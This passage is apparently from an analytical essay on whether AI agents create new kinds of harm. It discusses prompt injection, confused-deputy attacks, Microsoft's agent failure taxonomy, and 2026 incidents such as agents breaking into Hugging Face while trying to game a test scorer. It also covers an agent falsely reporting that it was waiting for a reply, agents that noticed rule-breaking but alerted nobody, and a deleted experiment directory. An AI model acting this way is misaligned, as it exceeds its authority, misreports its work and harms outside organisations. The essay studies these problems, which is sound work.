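| 30.5% (all tasks) | 56% |
| 72% (programming) | 82% |

An insurer's agent probably belongs near the top of this table, because no test fails when a letter goes to the wrong customer.

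Even when feedback exists, agents may ignore it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases (about 60 runs) no agent acted on it. They also describe an agent that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

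Wang and colleagues looked only at failures, so they can't say how often agents notice their mistakes and succeed. Their percentages are rough because they had Claude analyse the runs and it read each one only once.

Most failed runs probably just waste time, while some successful ones do damage, so p^n can't simply replace the middle factor in the expected-harm formula. In one run that counted as a success, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted a directory that held the only copy of a long experiment, destroying weeks of computation. Across Rahman and colleagues' runs, an AI judge identified 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required, and 75% of them were irreversible. The count is approximate because a second AI judge often disagreed about which actions were unsafe.

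### Can a difference of degree become one of kind?

One could accept all of this and still object to the word "amplified", on the grounds that a large enough difference of degree is a difference in kind. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, says that small deviations can accumulate into "qualitatively different, often unsafe outcomes". Qi and colleagues also see a qualitative change, and point out that a minor early error can cascade into high-impact actions.

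The objection is most convincing when harm happens too often or too fast for people to correct it. Suppose the insurer keeps its reviewers, but they can check only 1,000 payments a day. If the agent makes 10,000 a day, the reviewers catch nine of the 100 errors. Payments have grown tenfold, but uncorrected errors have grown from one to 91. Speed has a similar effect. Anthropic recorded several requests per second at the peak of the espionage campaign. At two per second, an agent takes 1,200 actions in the ten minutes someone might need to notice a problem. Past some point, people can no longer prevent or undo the harm and can only compensate the victims, which is different from review working slightly less well.

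Defenders of the amplification view can reply that the formula still works in this case. If 1% of payments are wrong and reviewers catch 90% of the errors, removing all review makes each payment ten times as likely to do harm. Any further increase has to come from more payments or larger losses. Irreversible harm also predates agents, since a clerk can shred the only copy of a contract. And the insurer could immediately make correction possible again by limiting the agent to 1,000 payments a day.

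The last part of the reply is weak. A medicine becomes a poison at a high enough dose, even if the doctor could have prescribed less. But the rest seems right that victims still lose money, privacy or fair treatment. Autonomy changes whether an existing remedy works. If the insurer had relied on staff to catch errors, and they can now see only a tenth of the payments, the harm is new by the remedy test, although the customer who didn't get her money has suffered a familiar loss.

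The objection therefore depends on whether agents already act faster than people can correct their mistakes. Anthropic's figures suggest that most of its customers' agents did not in early 2026, when a human appeared to be involved in nearly three-quarters of tool calls. But an average across a million calls can hide the few systems that nobody is checking. Some harms also become impossible to reverse sooner than others. A bank can sometimes recall a payment after it has been sent, but a medical letter cannot be made private again once a stranger has read it.

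## Are attacks on agents new or old security problems?

More speed and less review make an agent's own mistakes worse, but they don't explain prompt injection weaknesses like EchoLeak, which could let a stranger's email expose a company's data. Security researchers have compared prompt injection with two much older weaknesses, so it is a good test of whether attacks on agents are new.

### Why a model can't keep instructions and data apart

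A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it has to read as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then predicts which token should come next. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV that tells the model to approve it. The model may follow that line because nothing in how it works separates the recruiter's instructions from the text of the CV.

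Developers try to add this distinction by dividing the text into labelled roles, such as one for the user and one for outside data like web pages, and training the model to give some roles priority over others. But *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports that swapping instructions between roles often left the model's output unchanged. The model might have mistaken the text's role, or it might have recognised the role and ignored the order of priority. The paper attributes the result to mistaken roles, and reports that the degree of confusion predicts whether an attack succeeds. If that is right, better training might reduce the problem, though a label that the model has to interpret is still weaker protection than a restriction it can't override.

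Developers can stop SQL injection, where an attacker's input contains database commands, by using parameterised queries. These send the command and the input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command. David C writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and is now rare on websites. Language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query, and he thinks they may never get one.

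None of this requires an agent, since the recruiter's model only gives a score. The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, before agents were common, so the attack is fairly new compared with older software but not compared with chatbots. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the agent version as the earlier attack "given time and reach". If the recruiter's model could also send invitations and open other applicants' files, the candidate could try to make it do those things as well as give a good score.

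### The confused deputy

David C suggests comparing prompt injection with a different old weakness, the confused deputy, a program that an outsider can trick into using its special privileges on their behalf.

The term "confused deputy" comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can execute, and could name a file for its debugging notes. Tymshare also wanted the compiler to collect statistics, so it let the compiler write to the directory that held both the statistics file and the billing records. One customer named the billing file for his debugging notes. He didn't have permission to write to it, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the records.

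Hardy found it hard to say what the compiler should have done. It couldn't refuse every request to write in that directory, because some customers might have legitimate access. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have been enough, because other files there were sensitive too. The problem arose because the compiler drew its authority from both Tymshare and the customer and had no way to keep the two apart.

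Hardy's remedy is the capability, a token that both identifies a file and gives permission to use it. A customer hands the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer who has no capability for the billing file can't direct the compiler to it.

Agents have the same problem with borrowed authority. A customer who emails an insurer can't open other people's claims, but the agent that reads her email may be able to. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* attributes this to ambient authority, where an agent can call every tool it has ever had access to, whatever its current task. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026), a paper on the security of open agent systems, gives "confused deputy" as another name for the misuse of an agent's tools.

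But an attacker can change more of what an agent does than the Tymshare customer could change of what the compiler did. The customer controlled only a file name, so the most he could do was put debugging notes in the wrong place. Text that an agent reads can affect how it uses any of its tools, and David C advises developers to plan as if the attacker had direct access to all of them. Tymshare's first repair wouldn't protect an agent either. The programmers had meant the compiler to write debugging notes on the customer's authority, and it only lacked a way to indicate this to the operating system, so they added a command that let it choose which authority to use. An attacker who emails an agent instructions to send other people's files can also instruct it to use the insurer's authority.

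The attack also has no fixed syntax. An attack on a database must include something the database recognises as a command, but any sentence that has the right effect will work on a language model. David C therefore warns against filters that block known phrases, since attackers can reword their instructions endlessly.

A human clerk may be the better comparison. A letter that seems to come from head office can trick a clerk into sending files to a thief, and a list of forbidden words wouldn't prevent this. Maner would have ruled out this comparison because a clerk isn't a machine, but it shows that tricking someone with ordinary language is an old kind of attack. The main difference is probably scale, because a text that works on one agent is likely to work on every copy of it, while a second clerk might not fall for the same letter.

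### How well do the old defences work?

Capabilities can still help. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a blog post by the security company Semgrep, recommends them for agents. If the insurer's agent can open only the sender's own file while it handles her email, no wording will make it send her anyone else's. David C cites a similar rule from an online discussion, that a model processing information from someone should have only that person's privileges. Neither protection depends on the model noticing the attack.

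They do make agents less useful, though. Suppose the insurer's agent also reads and pays invoices from garages. A garage has no right to take money from the insurer's account, so under this rule the agent couldn't pay any invoice. If the insurer lets the agent pay anyway, a dishonest garage can put an instruction to overpay in its invoice. A limit of $2,000 per payment would reduce the loss but wouldn't prevent the theft. According to The Record, a cybersecurity news site, the rule's author acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

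The alternative is to let the agent keep its powers and rely on the model to resist attacks, but the evidence on this is discouraging. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* reports that leading models score almost perfectly on standard tests of prompt injection, yet human testers and adaptive attacks routinely succeed against them close to 100% of the time. This is probably because a standard test uses a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can adapt after each failure. The paper takes these results from studies published in 2025, so newer models may do better. The high success rates are also for skilled, persistent attackers, so they don't show how often an ordinary attack works.

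Even a model that resisted most attacks might not be safe enough. If each malicious email independently has a 1% chance of succeeding and an attacker sends an agent 500 different ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. A parameterised query, by contrast, would block all 500 attempts at SQL injection.

Partial defences are still worth having. David C recommends marking outside text as data, which makes the model less likely to follow instructions in it. He also recommends recording what the agent does, because attackers usually have to refine an attack over several attempts, and the company can notice a series of failed tool calls before one succeeds. But he advises buyers to be wary of any product claimed to stop prompt injection altogether, and suggests that companies that can't tolerate the remaining risk may have to avoid using language models for the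 task.

### Microsoft's 2026 revision

In June 2026, Microsoft revised the list of agent failures that its AI Red Team had published the year before. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* gives four reasons:

- Open-source agents had spread faster than security teams were ready for. OpenClaw came out in January 2026, and an audit shortly afterwards found 512 vulnerabilities in it.
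- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the usual way to connect agents to tools, and the public record of software vulnerabilities gained 99 entries for related software in 2025.
- Agents that operate a computer through its screen had moved from research into commercial use.
- The red team had spent a year attacking agents that companies were actually using, whereas the first list had relied largely on interviews and forecasts.

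The revision adds seven failure modes:

| Added failure mode | What happens | How Microsoft compares it with earlier problems |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | An attacker tampers with an outside component, such as a tool's description | Calls it novel |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to fit the task redirect the agent's goal | Separates it from agent compromise, which was on the 2025 list |
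| Inter-agent trust escalation | An agent claims a false identity or permissions it lacks, and another agent accepts the claim | Likens it to the confused deputy |
| Computer use agent visual attack | Something on the screen looks harmless to people but carries instructions for the agent | Finds no meaningful precedent in the 2025 list |
| Session context contamination | Material that an attacker plants early in a task skews later steps | Makes no comparison |
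| MCP / plugin abuse | An attacker exploits the trust that agents place in connected tools | Updates the 2025 coverage of compromised functions |
| Capability / architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools or internal design | Considers it mostly a matter of reputation in chatbots, but a help to attackers in agents |

Microsoft calls these "seven new failure modes", but most are new only in that they weren't on the 2025 list. It describes only one, the compromised supply chain, as "novel".

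Microsoft also writes that the year's findings "confirmed some predictions, falsified others". Its announcement doesn't list the predictions in either group, though a list of the failed ones would help to show whether the 2025 labels were any good. The red team got past human approval more consistently than it exploited any other weakness. Mondaq's *Every AI Agent In Your Enterprise Needs A Human* reports that Microsoft elsewhere calls overreliance on such review "a systemic risk". Memory poisoning and prompt injection through outside material were also frequent, and the red team often combined them.

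In 2025, Bryan and colleagues classed all of these as existing failures, and none of their ten novel failures appears among the findings that Microsoft highlights. This suggests that agents' most pressing security problems are known ones made worse, but the evidence is weak because several of the novel failures require groups of agents, and Microsoft doesn't report how many of the systems it attacked had more than one agent.

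### Which of the attacks are new?

People who attack agents mostly have familiar goals. *SoK* (2026), a classification of attacks on agents, lists data theft and unauthorised access among these goals. Microsoft's summary of its 2026 Digital Defense Report mentions malicious commands, stolen data and stolen computing capacity. Even the theft of computing capacity would have been familiar to Tymshare, which sold computer time.

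In the same report, according to Mondaq, 52% of the attack activity Microsoft observed over 90 days against AI systems on Azure, its cloud service, involved getting malicious links into the output of models and tools. Attempts to defeat a model's safety rules accounted for 16%, abuse of tools and agents for 12%, and abuse of identities and passwords for 10%. These percentages describe attempts rather than losses and cover AI systems in general, so they don't measure how much damage attacks on agents cause.

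Microsoft has also stated that AI "doesn't create a new class of attack". This seems to refer to criminals who use AI to find and exploit weaknesses, so it doesn't contradict the "novel" label in the company's taxonomy.

That label is partly right. Agents choose and use tools by reading descriptions in ordinary language, which often come from outside suppliers. Someone who alters a description can change what an agent does without touching any code, and Microsoft argues that this attack surface "did not exist before" agents began reading such descriptions. This passes the enabler test if the baseline is ordinary software. But people have long hidden malicious programs inside useful ones, and Hardy wrote about these "Trojan horses" in 1988. Similarly, some of the 336 malicious plugins found in OpenClaw's marketplace were programs for stealing passwords and other credentials, disguised as trading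 bots.

Most of Microsoft's recommended defences are also standard for software. Microsoft tells companies to list every component an agent uses, verify who published it, and lock the version so that nobody can change it unnoticed. These measures can confirm that a description is the one its publisher released, but not that it is harmless. To catch harmful descriptions, Microsoft recommends scanning them for hidden instructions, which has the same difficulty as any other filter on ordinary language.

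Trust escalation between agents is an older problem, as Microsoft's comparison with the confused deputy implies. Suppose one of the insurer's agents tells another that it has permission to approve large claims. If the second agent accepts this without checking, an attacker who controls the first can approve whatever he likes. Microsoft recommends cryptographic proof of identity and advises against granting permissions just because an agent claims to have them. Ordinary code can check both identity and permissions, and the wording of the message can't change the result. The old remedy therefore works well for agents, although it won't stop an attacker who gains control of an agent that does have the permission.

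Whether visual attacks look new depends on whether they are compared with earlier attacks on AI or with attacks on people. Microsoft writes that agents working through a screen bring attack surfaces "with no analogue in earlier AI security work", but that they also expose models to tricks previously aimed at people. An agent that falls for a misleading button on a web page has made the same mistake as many human users. A message that only the agent can detect is less familiar, because a person watching the same screen would see nothing wrong.

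Microsoft's taxonomy classes memory poisoning as an existing problem, but Microsoft writes elsewhere that AI memory "creates a new attack surface". One reason to call the attack new is how long its effect can last. *SOK* (2026), a survey of the outside data and tools that agents rely on, distinguishes agent risks, which persist across sessions, from ordinary language model risks, which often end with a single response. The insurer could remove a poisoned instruction by restoring an earlier copy of the agent's memory, as it would restore a damaged database. But it would first have to find out when the poisoning happened, which could be hard if the planted sentence looks like any other note about a customer.

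## Is it new when an agent does harm that nobody asked for?

Prompt injection needs an attacker, but an agent can also do harm when nobody wants it to. Suppose an insurer asks an agent to settle 200 claims by Friday. The agent can't settle some of them because a hospital hasn't sent the medical records. It finds a doctor's password in an old email, logs in to the hospital's system and downloads the records. Then it settles all 200 claims correctly and on time.

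This is probably the best candidate for a harm that only agents cause. The insurer set a legitimate task, so nobody misused the agent. The agent also completed the task, so "malfunction" isn't quite the right word either. A list of risks that covers only misuse and error would leave out what happened to the hospital.

The case fits Chan and colleagues' view that agency is "distinct from mistakes or bugs". Their account of agency draws partly on principal-agent theory, which economists use to study delegation. One person, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, without saying how to do it. The two have different incentives and know different things, so the agent may do the job in a way that the principal would have forbidden. For example, a builder might deliberately leave out the insulation to finish a house on time, though nobody told him to.

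Some recent lists do have categories for such cases. *JANUS* has one for risks that originate with the agent, "even in the absence of malicious intent". But it attributes them to vague or imperfect instructions, and its typical failures are mostly mistakes, such as acting on a wrong assumption or overlooking that one task depends on another. In its example, an agent plans to update a graphics driver for a new job, which would break an earlier job that needs the old version. The agent that logged in to the hospital could have done so without misunderstanding anything, so MIT's subdomain for AI that acts against human goals or values would fit it better. Since a missing category can always be added to a list, the argument that such harm is new has to rest on what caused it.

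### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets, obtained production credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

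Nobody had told the agents to do this. They were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, an agent had to break into a practice program and retrieve a hidden piece of text called the flag. OpenAI ran the test in an environment it believed it had sealed off from the internet, and left out some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

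In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did and why. Two of them work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report that about 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Each agent had instructions to use one particular weakness and a warning that it would fail if it used any other.

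This was probably impossible for many tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed the scorer would also check the record of their work and fail them for not using the intended weakness. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. Either way, the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check how an agent had found the flag.

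About 700 agents took part, sharing what they found on an improvised message board. Many of them recognised that they shouldn't be doing it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to join in, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it thought the email would manipulate a real person. But of the 533 agents active on the message board at the height of the attack, over 90% quickly took part. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent did so.

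These findings about what the agents knew are less certain than the damage. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and over a thousand transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. That model had taken part in the attack, and they say they can't rule out that it misled them. They used only 10 to 30 transcripts to judge whether agents knew they were out of bounds. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what produces its behaviour.

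OpenAI also made many mistakes. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. It fixed the weaknesses it knew about and restarted its cyber tests two days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

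OpenAI had also unintentionally encouraged this kind of behaviour in training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent got access to the original through a flaw in the set-up and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI found that such probing became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model.

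### Real targets in pretend exercises

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

The models were supposed to find a flag by attacking a fictional company. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the environment, meant that it did have access. The prompt also set no limits on where the models could look. Neither firm had properly checked the connections beforehand or watched the runs as they happened.

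The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What was injured | What the model concluded | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A company lost credentials and exposed several hundred rows of data | The target was real | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | A malicious package ran on 15 systems, and a security company lost credentials | The target might be real, but was probably simulated | Continued |
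| Internal research model (one run) | An attacker's access to one company's application | The target was real | Stopped |

Only the Opus 4.7 runs look much like the insurer's example, but they still differ because the insurer never told its agent to break in to anything, whereas Anthropic had told Claude to attack a company and had misinformed it about which companies it could reach. In two of the four runs, Opus 4.7 reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic also says, more broadly, that models which recognised a real system continued because they assumed it was part of the challenge. That would cover all four runs, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that only two of them contained this reasoning.

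Mythos 5 showed bad judgement more than disobedience. It wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's calendar showed 2026. Anthropic thinks the model went too far, whatever it believed.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found similar behaviour in its own tests in late July. In 10 of 122 runs of cyber security challenges, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026), AISI tested seven models with internet access on and misuse filters off. In the most serious incident, an agent tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project.

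As far as AISI knows, nobody was harmed. Willison (2026) quotes AISI's technical paper as saying that the attempts were unsuccessful. The attempts are therefore failure modes and evidence of a risk. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI saw "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", but "novel" here describes the agents' conduct rather than any harm.

AISI found an unsanctioned action in about one run in 12, while Anthropic found that Claude got into a real organisation's systems in about one run in 23,500. The two rates aren't comparable because they count different things. Neither rate is a good guide to agents in ordinary use, which have more safeguards and are rarely told to hack anything. The problem also occurs outside these tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* says METR has documented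 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. This category is broad and includes acts that may hurt nobody, such as faking a result.

### Could something other than an agent have done this?

A chatbot without tools could at most have described an attack on Hugging Face, so compared with chatbots, these break-ins pass the enabler test.

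Ordinary software makes it harder to argue that such harm is new, because a program without an AI model can also do harm that its author didn't want. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that spread across the early internet by breaking into one stranger's computer after another. It disabled thousands of them, though he apparently didn't mean to damage any.

But Morris had written the routines that broke in. Nobody at OpenAI wrote an instruction to enter Hugging Face or knew beforehand that the agents would try. OpenAI accurately calls the result "dangerous actions that no human directed", a description that wouldn't fit Morris's program. The Mythos 5 case is closer to Morris's. The model chose to publish a malicious package, but the package then spread like any other, and the model didn't know the security company existed until the package got there.

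A person could have done all of these things, with more time. Anthropic says its models used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords. OpenAI's agents found flaws nobody knew about, which is harder, but human hackers do that too.

### Ordinary break-ins and careless operators

One argument that agents only make known harms worse is that the injuries are familiar. Hugging Face lost credentials, code and data, as victims of hacking have for decades. OpenAI's report says that groups of attacking agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and recommends standard precautions, such as giving each user as little access as possible. It adds that agents greatly increase what an attacker can do, which suggests they make a known harm worse rather than create a new one.

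This seems right as far as the injuries go. Someone who thinks the harm is new could reply that an attacker's motive matters to potential victims, because companies often plan their security around people who might gain something from attacking them. Hugging Face became a target because it might have held clues about a test. One of the companies in Anthropic's report became a target because its website shared a name with a fictional company. Both would have had trouble predicting this. But Morris's program didn't choose its victims for their money or secrets either, and a company that protects itself against every stranger is also protected against agents with unusual reasons.

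On the deflationary reading, the people who set up the tests are also to blame. Anthropic considers its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and alignment is how well a model does what people want.) OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a partly AI-generated entry in a general database of AI incidents, attributes the breaches to a malfunction caused by misconfigured test environments. Such a case can therefore at least be catalogued under an existing heading.

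This explanation is mostly convincing for Anthropic's incidents. If the test machines had been offline, as described in the prompt, no real company would have been harmed. Anthropic has a reason to prefer it, because fixing a network setup is easier than fixing a model. But the facts Anthropic reports support the explanation reasonably well, especially for the model that stopped.

That argument is less convincing for Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents broke through the controls that should have kept them in, using weaknesses that OpenAI didn't know about, rather than finding an open connection. OpenAI should have built better controls, but one could say the same after any burglary through a weak lock. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

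Configuration also can't explain why some agents did harm when others in much the same position didn't, so their behavior depended partly on the agents themselves. At OpenAI, a few agents read the message board and left it alone. At AISI, one of seven models took 17 of the 19 actions, which is hard to attribute to the set-up unless that model did far more of the runs than the others.

The best evidence for the view that this harm is not new comes from an experiment OpenAI ran afterwards. OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, and the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. This preliminary result suggests that OpenAI could have prevented most of the trouble without changing the model. But an instruction to stay within bounds works only if the model follows it, whereas a technical barrier would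 have stopped the agents whatever they decided. So the experiment also partly confirms that the agents' decisions mattered.

The break-in needed both OpenAI's set-up and the agents' choice, so neither is clearly the root cause. The same problem came up with the agent that deleted old insurance claims to free up space, and the evidence from 2026 doesn't resolve it.

### Shortcuts in older AI and in people

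Researchers knew that AI systems take unwanted shortcuts long before agents could browse the web. They call it reward hacking, which means earning a reward in a way its designers didn't intend. In OpenAI's example from about a decade ago, an AI system was supposed to win a boat race in a video game, but it got points for hitting targets along the way, so it learned to hit the same targets repeatedly and never finished the race.

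The most important similarity between the boat and the agents at Hugging Face is that both pursued a high score instead of what the score was supposed to measure. OpenAI therefore treats the incident as a severe case of a known problem. By that reasoning, the only change is that this kind of failure can now do harm more widely.

One reply is that the boat couldn't hurt anybody, and an old failure mode that can now injure people may deserve to count as a new risk. This is the familiar problem of whether a difference of degree can become a difference of kind.

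The other is that the boat game contained no rule against going in circles, whereas OpenAI's agents had a rule, wrote that they were breaking it and continued. If their written reasoning is a fair guide, this is a real difference. A designer can fix the boat's behaviour by scoring the race properly, but it is less clear what to fix in a system that can state the rule correctly and still break it.

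But the boat was already an agent in some of Chan and colleagues' senses. It had a goal and chose its own means, though it had no direct impact on the world. The example supports the view that the trouble comes from agency and not from language models, but it also shows that the trouble is older than the agents businesses now use. The shortcut is old if the baseline includes all earlier AI, though there is a better case for calling it new if agents are compared only with chatbots.

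Human employees are an even closer precedent. Staff at the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The bank's aim of opening more accounts was legitimate, but many employees pursued it in a harmful way. Like the agents with impossible tasks, they could hardly meet their targets honestly.

Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, compares the agents with something even older, the genie of folk tales who grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have wanted, and calls their conduct "genie behavior". People evidently understood this danger of delegation well enough to tell stories about it. But the comparison with employees is more useful, because a story doesn't much help someone who has to prevent the harm.

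Our moral intuitions about employees apply fairly well to agents. We think a clerk who can't finish a task by honest means should say so, and OpenAI now wants its models to do the same. We also judge people partly by what they were trying to do. Fortune (2026) reports that a Hugging Face employee who investigated the attack said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". We would say something similar of a clerk who borrowed a password to meet a deadline, but that wouldn't make either intrusion acceptable.

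The remedies for a clerk's dishonesty work less well on agents. The threat of dismissal doesn't work on an agent, as the case of the deleted claims showed. A company can also hope that a dishonest clerk's colleagues will report him, but none of the agents that noticed the attack at OpenAI alerted a human. By the remedy test, then, something here is new, although the injury and the temptation are old. A company can partly make up for the weaker remedies by reading an agent's reasoning while it works, which it can't do with a clerk. OpenAI estimates that its present monitoring of models' reasoning, which it wasn't using on these tests, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

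### When nobody is to blame

Suppose the insurer had taken every reasonable precaution, including testing its agent, limiting its access and monitoring its work, and the agent still found a way into the hospital's systems. The patients would have lost their privacy, but it may be unfair to blame the insurer for something it couldn't foresee, and it makes little sense to blame the agent.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). We normally hold people responsible only for what they know about and can control. Matthias argued that neither the maker nor the operator of a learning machine can fully predict what it will do, so there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. He was writing about learning machines in general, nearly two decades before today's agents, so if the gap is a harm at all, agents didn't introduce it.

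It is probably better to treat the gap as an obstacle to a remedy. The patients' records have been exposed whether or not anyone is to blame. The gap affects who should compensate the patients, a question that arose long ago in law with employees. In many countries, an employer has to pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it chose and supervised them properly. The rationale is roughly that whoever benefits from the work should also bear its risks. A court can therefore decide who pays without first deciding that the employer deserves blame.

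Courts or legislators would have to extend this rule to cover agents, though they wouldn't need to invent a new one. The rule normally requires that the employee committed a wrong, and the law doesn't generally treat a program as capable of committing one. An employer also doesn't usually pay for what an employee does entirely for his own purposes, but that exception would rarely help the insurer, whose agent took the records to settle the insurer's claims.

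Employers can also be at fault themselves. Chan and colleagues give the example of negligent hiring, where an employer is liable for taking on someone it should have known was unsuitable. Most of the 2026 cases look more like this than like Matthias's gap. Unlike the insurer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Irregular had not done everything right. OpenAI restarted its tests after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. Anthropic and Irregular had not checked whether their environment was sealed, and Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone".

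A patient may want someone to admit having wronged her, as well as compensation. An insurer that had taken every reasonable precaution could pay her, but it couldn't honestly make that admission. People whose houses burned down because of a stray spark have been in the same position.

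## Do groups of agents and mass delegation create new harms?

Groups of agents and mass delegation are reasonable places to look for harms that earlier AI didn't cause. The insurer whose agent broke into the hospital's systems could say which agent did it, but when several agents cause harm together, each may have worked exactly as its makers intended. Other harms might arise only after people have handed over so many decisions to agents that they can't easily take them back.

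### Working agents, failing groups

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of groups by what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. (This is the Cooperative AI Foundation report that probably led MIT to add a subdomain for multi-agent risks.)

| Failure | What the agents want | What goes wrong | Older counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
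| Miscoordination | The same thing | Their ways of getting it don't fit together | Drivers who learned different rules of the road |
| Conflict | Different things, though they could all gain by cooperating | They end up worse off than they had to be | Fishermen who empty a shared lake |
| Collusion | Different things, and people want them to compete | They cooperate at someone else's expense | A cartel |

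Hammond and colleagues argue that making each agent do what its owner wants won't prevent these failures. One of their examples is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. Suppose 100 people want a table in a town with ten restaurants of ten tables each. If each person's agent books one table, everyone gets one. But if each agent books a table at every restaurant, the first ten agents take all 100 and the other 90 people get nothing. Testing one of these agents alone would reveal no problem, because booking ten tables does little harm when nobody else does it.

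People could always have done this by telephone, but few would have spent an afternoon on it. Hammond and colleagues point out that many social arrangements work only because the number of people, and how much each can do, are limited. Agents remove such limits, which is a good reason to expect more of this behaviour. But the behaviour isn't new, and asking for a deposit is an established remedy.

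Groups of people can also fail when every member follows the rules, a familiar problem in large bureaucracies. Suppose one department at the insurer won't pay a claim without a certain form, and another won't issue the form until the claim has a payment number. The customer never gets her money, although no clerk has made a mistake.

Whether group failures are new depends heavily on what they are compared with. Hammond and colleagues leave out any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system, so everything on their list is new compared with the risks from a single agent, or at least different or harder to deal with. Their claim that the risks are also distinct from those of less advanced technologies needs separate evidence. They concede that the factors behind the failures, such as unequal information and lack of trust, "are not specific to AI systems".

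In an experiment on miscoordination, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without the special training. The result shows that two systems can each follow their training and still block the road. But the researchers gave them incompatible rules, and two human drivers taught the same rules might have done no better. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, though they warn that conflict and collusion could get worse.

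For conflict, they cite a 2024 test in which groups of language-model agents shared a lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Today's models may do better, and we can't tell from this figure how people would have done. The problem is much older than AI. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described it among people and called it the tragedy of the commons.

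### High prices without a cartel

Collusion between algorithms has been documented for longer than the other two failures. Two shops that sell the same thing would both earn more if they both kept their prices high, but each can gain customers by undercutting the other, so competition normally pushes prices down. The members of a cartel secretly agree not to undercut one another, so customers pay higher prices.

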